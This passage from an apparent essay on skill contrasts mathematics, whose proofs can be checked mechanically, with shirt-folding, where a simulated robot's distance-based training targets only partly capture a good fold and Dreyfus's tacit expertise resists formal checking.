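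This bears less directly on coping, because mathematics is unusual in having rules that settle whether a proof is correct. A program can apply those rules without judging whether the proof is ugly or illuminating. No comparable rules settle whether someone has folded a shirt well. The distances that Larchenko's simulated robot practiced against captured only part of what makes a fold good, and no one has yet written a program to check for the best position that Dreyfus's skilled performer senses but can't state.
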